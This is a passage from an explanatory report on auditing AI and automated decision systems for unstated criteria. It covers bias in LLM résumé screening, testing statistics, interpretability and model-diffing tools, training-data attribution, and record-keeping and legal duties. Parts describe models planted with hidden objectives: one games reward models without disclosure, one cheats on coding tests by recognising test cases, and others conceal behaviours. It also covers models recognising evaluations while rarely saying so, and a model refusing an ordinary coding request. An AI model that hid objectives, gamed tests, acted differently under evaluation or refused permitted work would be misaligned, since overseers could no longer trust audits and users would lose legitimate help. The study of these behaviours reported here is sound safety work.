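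The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three for reasoning before the decision removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. For that last test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected nearly everyone. Across the whole study, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was the cause, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it.

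An auditor who tests the same model with a simpler prompt is testing a different system, and could approve a model that treats people differently once an employer uses it. Reading the model's written reasoning wouldn't have corrected the mistake. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either one. In one task in *Value Leakage* (2026), a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, chose between activities and leaned towards the one it preferred. Its full reasoning sometimes noted that the choice couldn't be truly random, but it also never mentioned the bias.

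Reasoning can also change the size of a gap. To track this, *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) cuts a model's reasoning into ten equal parts. It gives the model the first part and makes it answer at once, then does the same with the first two parts, and so on. Comparing the probability of a yes across a counterfactual pair at each cut shows where the gap grows or shrinks. The paper concludes that reasoning removes some biases but creates more.

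Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the gaps by changing the models' internal activity, which requires access to the weights. At each layer, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about White people and over texts about Black people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, u, associated with race. They did the same for gender. While a model reads a résumé, their method, *affine concept editing*, replaces v with

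v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far the list extends along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the White average is 3 and the Black average is 1, then b is 2. A résumé at 3.5 and another at 0.5 both move to 2, and neither list changes in any other direction. The edit removes the difference along u without telling the model to ignore race.

In the four open models the researchers edited, the edit usually cut the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts. This is good evidence that the colleges' racial associations, and not only their prestige or location, caused much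 of the gap.

More recent studies partly support these findings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when screening Japanese-style résumés, even when told to disregard names and gender. In Gao and colleagues' study, most of the newer models also favoured women or Black candidates, but usually by less than two points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by gender or race. Their prompts named the employer but didn't describe its culture or include a top-10% rule, so the small gaps don't show how these models would behave with the kind of prompt that produced the largest gaps for Karvonen and Marks.

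### What testing can miss

A rule that rarely applies can escape a large test. If a rule fires on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random inputs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a rule applies to one in a thousand inputs, 1,000 tests have a 37% chance of missing it. A tester needs about 2,995 tests for a 95% chance of triggering it, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 0.05.

A test can trigger an unstated rule without the tester recognising it. New York's DNA software discarded loci so often that a dozen random mixtures would probably have triggered the function responsible, but a tester with nothing to compare the ratios with would have had no reason to question them.

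Counterfactual pairs help with both problems if the tester suspects the right factor. Suppose a system refuses any loan form with an empty box, and one form in a thousand has one. A tester may need to submit thousands of random forms to include one with an empty box, but would see the refusal at once after emptying a box on an approved form and resubmitting it.

If the system's answers vary from run to run, a single flip may be due to chance. With fifty suspected factors and a significance threshold of 0.001, the tester needs at least eleven flips, even if they all go the same way. If the factor had no effect, the chance of all eleven going the same way would be 2 × 0.5¹¹, or just under 0.001. If a factor flips one application in a thousand, collecting eleven flips takes about 11,000 pairs on average. Rules that depend on two factors together are even harder to detect, because fifty factors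 form 1,225 combinations of two, and correcting for all of them lowers the threshold to about 0.00004.

Testing more pairs will not reveal a factor that nobody has proposed. Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline can also miss a real effect in any single run. In five runs on one model in the loan task, it found a gender bias every time, a preference for good English four times and a preference for minority applicants twice, though the runs never contradicted each other. People can add their own suspicions to the list of factors to test, and AI agents that choose each new test based on the last one can search further, but neither can guarantee that the list is complete.

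Finally, a system may act differently if it notices that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), a safety organisation, warns that a model that can recognise tests and deceive people might appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently afterwards. These findings don't concern loans or hiring, and they don't show that any model has hidden a criterion from an auditor this way. But artificial applications, such as one from a janitor who earns $156,564, could give a test away. Testers can reduce this risk by editing real past applications and submitting them through the system's usual form, although they can't tell from the decisions alone whether the model took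 the applications for real ones.

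## What do a model's internals and training data add to an audit?

A tester who sees only inputs and outputs has to guess which factor to vary. In a *white-box test*, the tester can also examine a model's weights or internal activity, which might suggest factors nobody had thought of. Some auditors can search the training data as well. Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested this kind of access in a blind audit described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

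Researchers trained a language model to write answers that reward models would score highly, even when users wouldn't want them. The training data included invented documents claiming that reward models favor certain features, such as chocolate in recipes. The model learned to add these features without disclosing why, so whether a reward model would score an answer highly became an unstated criterion.

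Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective. The successful teams examined the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, wrote prompts meant to expose the objective, and searched the training data.

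This doesn't prove that an auditor needs such access. Only one team worked without it, and Marks and colleagues introduced one technique that doesn't require the weights, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Searching the data was also unusually useful because the data contained documents that described the hidden preferences, whereas a bank's loan files would contain no document saying that its officers marked down people born abroad.

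### An AI agent audits 56 models

Human auditors are scarce, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor. The agent audits 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. These behaviours include flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The models rarely disclose their behaviour when asked.

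Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 times on each model with each tool. In each run, the agent questioned the model until the agent had produced 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then made ten guesses. The run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. Some of the results appear below.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
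| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| A prepared opening for the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| A white-box tool that pushes the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. These techniques are all black-box, and they had no added benefit until the helper took over choosing prompts.

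White-box tools helped on only some models. Among models that had learned from documents and were less resistant to disclosure, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the less resistant models that had learned from conversations. On the more resistant models, they lowered the rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

Extra information can make an auditor worse. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a *tool-to-agent gap*, in which a tool turns up good evidence that the agent then fails to use. Often the agent didn't try the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could have had the model continue raw text, it never did. Noisy tools also diverted effort. Agents that read summaries from an automated testing program questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used their questions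 to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

In other runs the agent saw the right evidence but misread it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognises the test cases. A sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of inputs and outputs in programming contests, which is close to the answer, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The agent had summaries that described this directly, but it reported flattery instead. A better agent might close some of this gap, since Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available in 2026.

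### Reading a model's activity

Auditors usually apply a sparse autoencoder to a model's internal activity, not to pairs of answers as in the analysis of preference data. It learns to rebuild v, a layer's list of numbers for one token, from a large dictionary of fixed directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

v ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant and each f is the strength of one feature. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one token. A feature is labeled by what the passages where it is strongest have in common, so it might be labeled "pets" if they all mention animals at home. The auditor can then run the model on ordinary prompts and look for features that should not be active.

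Suppose the "pets" feature in a bank's language model becomes active when an applicant mentions a dog. This shows only that the model has registered the mention of a dog, as it would register anything else in the application. To find out whether the dog affects the loan decision, the auditor can set the feature's strength to zero and check whether decisions change, or return to counterfactual pairs with the dog as a factor worth testing.

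Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, measured how much this distinction matters. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from a form with ten fields. Each model's hidden rule used between one and four of the fields. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions. When a model had learned to explain its rule truthfully, asking the model about it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When a model gave no explanation or a false one, sparse autoencoders offered no reliable benefit.

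Tools based on gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. A gradient measures how much the model's margin between "yes" and "no" would change if a field's representation changed slightly, so it reflects whether the model uses the field. The other tools' outputs depended mostly on which fields were on the form and their values, so the bank's auditor would be left with a list of everything in the application.

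### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can ignore whatever the two versions share. *Model diffing* is the comparison of two models to find what changed. One method gives both versions the same ordinary text, subtracts their activity at each position, and averages the results:

δ = average of (v_after − v_before)

The auditor can translate δ into the words it most resembles, or add a magnified copy of δ to the model's activity and read what the model writes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced this method, which often reveals the subject of a narrow fine-tuning even though the model is reading unrelated text. If the bank had fine-tuned its model on invented documents about reliable dog owners, words about dogs might appear while the model was reading a weather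 report.

Other methods compare the weights or the output probabilities. *Diff Mining* (2026) lists the tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely across ordinary text, including tokens whose increase is too small to show up in the model's answers. This requires access only to the output probabilities, not to the model's internal activity.

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a direction in model A and another in model B, and the share

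R = |d_A| / (|d_A| + |d_B|)

shows whose feature it is. A share near 0.5 means that both models have it, and a share near 1 means that only A does. Some apparent differences come from the method, however. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial example in which features that seemed to belong to one model were active unusually often, until the researchers changed the number of features and the size of the dictionary. The fine-tuning data can also mislead an auditor. A feature may look new only because the new data contain a subject that the old data didn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a remedy in which researchers retrain the dictionary with each combination of old or new model and old or new data, and keep only the features that need both the new model and the new data.

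### Tracing a behaviour to its source

Suppose the auditor has established that the model favours dog owners. To repair it, the bank needs to know which training examples taught it to. With unlimited money, it could remove each example in turn, retrain the model and see whether the preference went away. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. If φ measures the behaviour and L(z) is the model's error on training example z, then

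influence of z = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇φ is how the behaviour changes as the weights change, ∇L(z) is how the error on z changes, and H describes how the total training error curves around the final weights. Suppose a model has only one weight, that raising it by one unit would raise φ by 3 and lower the error on z by 2, and that H is 4. The influence of z is then −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5, so counting z slightly more in training would strengthen the behaviour.

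A real model has billions of weights, so H is too large to calculate and researchers have to approximate it. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples this way. At that rate, a million would take about 13 days. They also note that influence functions tend to select examples that share words with the test question, and that simple word matching has sometimes done as well. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found the estimates unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

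Kowal and colleagues were better at finding the data responsible for a behaviour, such as malice or flattery, when they replaced the test question with a direction in the model's activity that represents the behaviour. A much simpler version only measures how far the model's activity on each example points in that direction. It took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples and was often nearly as good as influence functions.

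An auditor can also **search the training data** for suspicious examples without estimating their influence, as OpenAI did when it searched for the word "goblin". *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general search of the training data for Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published that data. A language model first describes every question and answer in the data with short phrases such as "uses formal vocabulary". Given a faulty answer, the program finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers closest to the fault, then counts which features recur in the questions paired with those answers.

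Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when nobody had asked for it, and the search traced this to elaborate wording in prompts. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from one set of programming exercises. The people who assembled the exercises presumably didn't intend the word to signal a request for code.

A search like this finds a correlation, so the similar examples it returns may not be the ones that taught the behaviour. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves training text by similarity and does not claim to estimate how the model would behave without that text. Subliminal learning is harder to trace because the data show no sign of the trait. Different methods can also select different examples, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone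 acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A bank could do this when tracing a decision to training data, just as it could when explaining why it refused a loan.

**Retraining.** The best check is to remove the suspected examples and train again. Murray and colleagues did this for another of Tülu 3's faults. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model replied that he hadn't. Its training data included about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, each paired with an answer rejecting the premise. The model had learned to reject such questions because of their form. Retraining with fewer of these examples reduced the fault, and so did adding questions with a true premise. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of false premises.

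In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire compared three ways of choosing which training data to remove. Its paper *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies OLMo 2 7B, an open model that became more willing to comply with certain harmful requests during preference training. An irrelevant feature of how the user put the request triggered this compliance. Goodfire had the model from before and after preference training, so it could calculate how the model's internal activity differed between complying and refusing. It then calculated the same kind of difference between the winning and losing answers in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely the two differences matched.

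Goodfire removed the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeated the preference training, which reduced harmful answers by 63%. Removing pairs chosen by an influence-style method or an LLM judge had less effect, although both did better than Goodfire's method when only a few pairs were removed. Scoring the full data cost about $30 with Goodfire's method, $320 with the influence-style method and $500 with the judge, not counting the work of building Goodfire's measure of the behaviour. Many of the top pairs looked mislabelled, with the compliant answer marked as the winner. Swapping the labels instead of deleting the pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%.

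Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had much less success with other behaviours. They first planted a behaviour by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. The model became broadly misaligned in 18.7% of test answers. Removing the 6,000 documents that an LLM judge ranked highest reduced this to zero. Using influence functions to choose the documents reduced it only to 12.2%, barely better than the 13.9% from removing documents at random.

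They then tried the methods on seven behaviours that nobody had planted in OLMo 3, such as using bold type, arguing both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% of documents that each method ranked highest. For nearly all of the behaviours, this reduced the behaviour no more than removing a random 10% did. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet the model kept producing such phrases. Most of the behaviours even appeared after training on programming problems alone. The clear exception was refusing harmful requests, which is also the kind of behaviour that Goodfire had traced.

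Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning brings the character out. If so, no particular fine-tuning examples are responsible for them. Their experiment used a low-compute form of fine-tuning and about 1% of the original data, so a full training run might behave differently. Still, a habit may not come from particular documents. Before searching for such documents, an auditor can compare versions of the model saved during training to find when a behaviour appeared. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* did this for Olmo 3 and found that safety-related values grew stronger when the model learned from example answers and weaker during preference training.

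### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

Most of the evidence for white-box tools comes from models with a planted behaviour, because researchers then know what the tools should find. But planting a behaviour also leaves traces in the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used different methods to plant the same three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that all models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then used several tools, including an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity.

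With the oracle's help, an investigator identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was only 10.8% when the researchers had worked the habit into the model's original preference data, which is closer to how an unplanned criterion would arise. It was 16.3% when they trained a fresh model of a different family on answers from a model with the habit. This is also a realistic way for a criterion to arise, since developers often train on other models' answers.

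Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that the training had damaged them: they were worse at general conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell from the original model's. When they retrained the models more gently, one white-box tool, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Some tools may therefore have done poorly on *Pando* partly because the test models were damaged.

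An auditor in these experiments also knows there is something to find, whereas a real auditor has to be able to conclude that a model has no hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues told their agent to identify the planted behaviour, and all 56 models had one. The agent can also submit nine wrong guesses alongside a right one without lowering its score.

Suppose a regulator examines 100 models, ten of which have a serious unstated criterion. The regulator's method finds 58% of those ten, the best rate in *AuditBench*, and wrongly flags 20% of the other 90. It would flag about six models correctly and 18 wrongly. The 20% is invented because *AuditBench* doesn't report a false positive rate.

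Papers on model diffing report false positives inconsistently. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that one method was scored on its detections at a fixed false-alarm rate and another by having a language model grade a description of the fine-tuning, so the two results can't be compared. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports no false positives and includes a check on models without a real difference. In its comparison with other methods, however, it uses "false positive" for a failure to find any feature behind the planted behaviour, which most people would call a miss.

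A tool can also correctly report a difference that doesn't matter. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods on a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Both missed that assumption and reported that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was true but a side effect of the fine-tuning.

### Unplanned criteria in released models

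Several audits of released models have found criteria that nobody planted for the auditor to discover. Murray and colleagues searched models from late 2025 with a black-box program that combines features of prompts and keeps the combinations that produce bad answers. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher", and warned that the request was probably illegal. When the researchers reworded the worst prompts, the faults usually persisted. The program looks for failures, so its results don't measure how often users encounter them.

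White-box comparison has also worked on released models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different companies without specifying which differences to look for. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature changed how much the model censored itself on topics sensitive in China. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controlled whether it refused to reproduce copyrighted text. The developers may have intended some of these behaviors. In tests on artificial data, their type of crosscoder found more of the real differences than older types but usually raised more false alarms, which Jiralerspong and Bricken consider a good trade for a safety audit.

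The most complete case links training data to behaviour. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to list the features that distinguish winning from losing answers in Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, before training a model on them. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's account of the same work, reports that predictions made this way closely matched what models later learned (R² = 0.9, where 1 would be perfect). Goodfire sells a product based on the method, but the data are public, so the examples are easy to check.

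Models trained on this data gave more web links in answers about sensitive topics, and nearly all the links were made up. Flattery hardly changed on average, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem, but it rose when users offered profound-sounding nonsense about physics. The models also became more likely to write comic stories about fish dying in a pond, because in one small cluster of examples the preferred answers told such a story and the rejected ones were refusals. Goodfire could only partly remove the invented links and the flattery.

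Ai2 (2026), which develops Olmo, says these findings were possible because it published the individual preference pairs, the model versions saved during training and the training recipes. Murray and colleagues had none of these for Claude, so they could show that the word "invoice" might lead it to refuse, but could not find the training examples that had taught it to do so.

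## What records and legal duties make unstated criteria auditable?

An auditor who discovers that the word "invoice" can make a model refuse a request still has to find out how that came about and whom it affected. This requires records that the developer kept at the time. For each change to the system, these records need to show what changed, why, who approved it, which tests the developer reran and which decisions came out differently.

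### A change record for the loan program

Suppose the bank had required its programmer to fill in a record before adding the line of code that rejects any application with an empty box. The figures are invented.

| Entry | What the programmer writes |
|---|---|
| What changed | Version 14 refuses any form with an empty box. Version 13 crashed on such forms. |
| Why | Crashes stopped the overnight run three times in March. |
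| Approved by | Head of lending, 2 April |
| Tests rerun | All 10,000 of last year's applications |
| Decisions affected | 200 forms had an empty box. Version 14 refuses all of them, including 140 that meet the published limits on income and debt. |
| Published description | The leaflet doesn't mention empty boxes. |

The last two entries would probably have saved Ben. If the head of lending had seen that the new line rejected 140 people who were promised acceptance in the leaflet, they could have changed the leaflet or had the program send incomplete forms back to applicants.

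To fill in the fifth entry, a programmer normally runs the same past applications through both versions and lists the ones that get different answers:

D = {x : f_old(x) ≠ f_new(x)}

Programmers usually compare the new version with the old one, but here the old version crashed on the forms that matter, so the programmer has to compare the new version with the leaflet. Both methods require the bank to have kept its past applications, and comparing the two versions also requires a working copy of the old program. The researchers who tested New York's DNA software didn't have a working copy of the old version. The bank also needs to store a version number with every decision so that it can find the people a bad version refused.

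The list has a blind spot. A rule that would not have affected anyone last year leaves D empty, however harsh it is.

Learned models need longer records, covering the training data, the instructions to labellers, the settings, and the model's weights before and after. For a chatbot, the records should also include how much each reward signal counted. In the earlier flattery example, only the weights on the two signals changed, so a record that only named the signals would have been the same before and after. Retraining also tends to change many decisions a little, with no single line to explain them. The auditor then has to look for patterns in D, for instance by checking whether forms with an empty box are more common in D than among the decisions that stayed the same.

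### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

When the system belongs to a government, changing its code can change public policy. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Citron, makes this argument largely from the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state began using in September 2004 to decide who qualified for Medicaid (public health coverage for people on low incomes), food stamps and other welfare. State programmers translated the law into "decision tables", and a contractor, EDS, built the software that applied them. By April 2007 the programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the tables.

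Some of these were unstated criteria, because they made decisions depend on something the law did not mention. The system refused food stamps to people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law, and refused Medicaid to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". Other rules left out a factor that should have counted, such as a household's phone bill. A few errors helped applicants, such as one that let college students get food stamps without working the required 20 hours a week. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5%. Caseworkers reviewed the results before they became final, but Citron cites research showing that people tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect a malfunction.

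American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it binds anyone. A programmer who adds a condition to a decision table binds every applicant without either step. Citron argues that an agency can correct code that contradicts a settled policy without consulting the public, but that some translations of policy into code go beyond interpretation and arguably make a new rule. Colorado's system included a question about whether people applying for food stamps were beggars. Citron requested the decision tables and the notes behind them, but received only the lists of corrections. The count of 900 errors comes from those lists, but they didn't show whether a programmer or an official had thought of the question about begging.

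The state was also slow to correct rules it knew were wrong. It took about two years to remove an unlawful income limit for women with breast or cervical cancer, although a newspaper had reported the problem. In the meantime, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the right result, and officials issued 5,943 pages of workarounds. Any model later trained on those case files would have had fictitious entries in its training data.

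*The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the wrong rules in benefits systems of that period more often to mistake or inattention than to bad intentions. Citron adds that Colorado's wrong rules came to light because the failure was so large, and that a milder failure might have stayed hidden.

Newer systems may leave even fewer records to request. Ho, Martin and colleagues, in *Evaluation as Due Process*, quote a state agency's claim that its AI system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". If that is accurate, nobody wrote a decision table. Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, argues that choosing the criteria for such a system is still a kind of rulemaking and that its designers can explain much about its design, function and use. For example, they could say what it is meant to predict and which label they trained it on. Strandburg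 accepts that it is still harder to judge how an inscrutable model will treat unusual cases.

### Conditions set at purchase

After the DNA case, Matthews and colleagues recommended that public laboratories press for openness when they buy software, because that is when they have the most influence. They found that some DNA programs had public defect lists and change logs, while others had secret ones or none. They want buyers to require these records, test plans, test results and design documents, or at least to favour vendors who provide them. They also suggest paying outsiders to find faults, and they object to licences that forbid independent testing or publishing the results.

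Permission to test a program is of little use if testing it is impractical. The New York program had no built-in way to run hundreds of comparisons, so the researchers had to write scripts to operate it and bypass its user access controls. They would like buyers to insist on batch testing and vendors to show important settings openly instead of hiding them in the code.

A public defect list would have helped defence lawyers if the laboratory had entered the impossible frequencies on it in 2011. But the developer decides what to enter, and the laboratory saw no need to report its repair. A purchase contract could avoid relying on the developer's judgement by requiring a report whenever a new version changes any result on an agreed set of cases. The laboratory's validation mixtures would have worked as that set, since the new function removed data from many of them.

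Citron proposes something similar for welfare systems. Independent policy experts would write invented cases with the correct answers, and the agency would run them before launch, during use and after each change in policy. Even a few cases can reveal errors, as in a 2007 audit of Texas's benefits system, where the software gave the wrong answer on food stamps in four of six test cases. Citron thinks contractors will skip such tests unless the contract requires them, because the lowest bid usually wins.

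### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

A bank that refuses to publish its program can still prove that it didn't switch programs between customers. Kroll and colleagues, whose *Accountable Algorithms* appeared earlier, recommend a *cryptographic commitment*. The bank takes the file containing its program, f, adds a long random number, r, and computes

c = H(f, r)

H is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string. The bank publishes c before it takes any applications. Outsiders can't work out f from c, but if the bank later shows f and r to an auditor, the auditor can recompute c and confirm that f is the program the bank committed to.

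A *zero-knowledge proof* lets applicants check their own decisions without seeing the program. For someone with form x and decision y, the bank proves that it knows an f and an r for which

H(f, r) = c and f(x) = y.

If Ana's and Ben's proofs match the same c, the same program judged both people. Such proofs take far more computing than the decisions themselves, which matters little for a small loan program but a great deal for a large language model.

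Ben's proof would be valid, because the committed program does refuse forms with an empty box. The commitment shows that the bank fixed its rule in advance, but it doesn't show that the rule matches the leaflet. To show that, the bank would also have to prove that f approves every form that meets the two published limits and refuses every other form. It couldn't, and the attempt would expose the extra line. This check works only because the leaflet is exact. If the leaflet promised to lend to "reliable borrowers", there would be no precise statement to prove.

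The commitment also covers only what the bank puts in the file. If the bank's website rejected incomplete forms before they reached the program, Ben would have no decision to check.

Commitments can protect change records too. The bank computes a string for each new record from the record and the previous string,

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ),

and publishes it. If someone later rewrites an old entry, the published strings no longer match. This prevents backdating but not lying, since a programmer can still enter a false reason on the day.

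### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring change records. In its preamble, the European Union (2024) states that tracing what high-risk systems do requires information about how they are developed and how they perform throughout their lifetime. But the duties for these systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and assessing people's credit, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

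Four of the coming duties matter most here:

- **Technical documentation.** The provider must describe the main design choices, the assumptions behind them, what the system is built to optimise, and relevant changes during its lifetime.
- **Data governance.** The provider must address how it collected, labelled and cleaned the data, and what it assumes the data measure. The makers of the American health-cost program would have had to examine their assumption that spending measures illness.
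- **Logging.** The system must record events automatically while it runs.
- **Substantial modification.** The provider must have the system assessed again after a change that it had not planned for in the first assessment, if the change affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose.

Ben's case would probably fall outside all four. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as the bank's original program. The same line added to a learned model would belong in the documentation if it counted as a relevant change. It probably wouldn't be a substantial modification, since the system would still be assessing loans. The provider makes that judgement first, as the DNA laboratory did.

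Older systems have a further exemption. If the bank's model is already in use on 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once its design undergoes "significant changes", and one added line does not seem significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

Ben would not see the documentation either, because it is for regulators. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can request it through the authority that supervises the market. The 2026 amendment also lets more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects the people the data describes, but a later auditor may be unable to repeat the test.

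Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. They must document how they trained a model and what they designed it to optimise, and give regulators this documentation on request. They must also publish a summary of the training content, using a European Commission template that covers the main sources, including public datasets, scraped websites, user data and text generated by other models. The summary can reveal that a developer trained on another model's output, but the template doesn't require developers to disclose which answers raters preferred or how much each reward signal counted.

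Under a law New York City has enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so a tool that selects 30% of women and 40% of men has a ratio of 0.75 for women. The law sets no minimum ratio. A tool that discarded every incomplete application would look fair in the audit if men and women, and people of every race, left boxes empty equally often. But the law also directly requires stated criteria, because employers must tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

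Few employers appear to comply. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems.

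The table applies these duties to the two kinds of change that earlier cases turned on.

| Duty | A line refusing incomplete forms, added to a learned model | A changed reward signal in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Yes, from December 2027, if the change is relevant and the system isn't exempt as an older one | Yes, under the rules for general-purpose models, but only regulators can see it |
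| EU logging | Would record events, but not necessarily the reason for a refusal | Only if the chatbot is part of a high-risk system |
| EU reassessment | Probably not | Only in a high-risk system, and only if the change is substantial |
| EU public training summary | No | No, unless the sources of data change too |
| New York City hiring audit | Only if it shifts selection rates between groups, and perhaps not until the next yearly audit | The same, if an employer uses the chatbot to screen candidates |

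### Published rules for chatbots

Some developers publish long documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. An auditor can use such a document as the list of stated criteria and compare it with what the tests find. The flattery in GPT-4o, for example, contradicted the Model Spec. Tests can also find habits that nobody would think to permit or forbid, such as the references to goblins.

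These documents describe what the developer intends, but a model's behavior can depart from them even when the text stays the same. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements. Language models wrote the test prompts and judged the answers, and the judges included models from the developer whose rules were being tested. The study found gaps in compliance of up to 20%, though some of those gaps may be the judges' errors.

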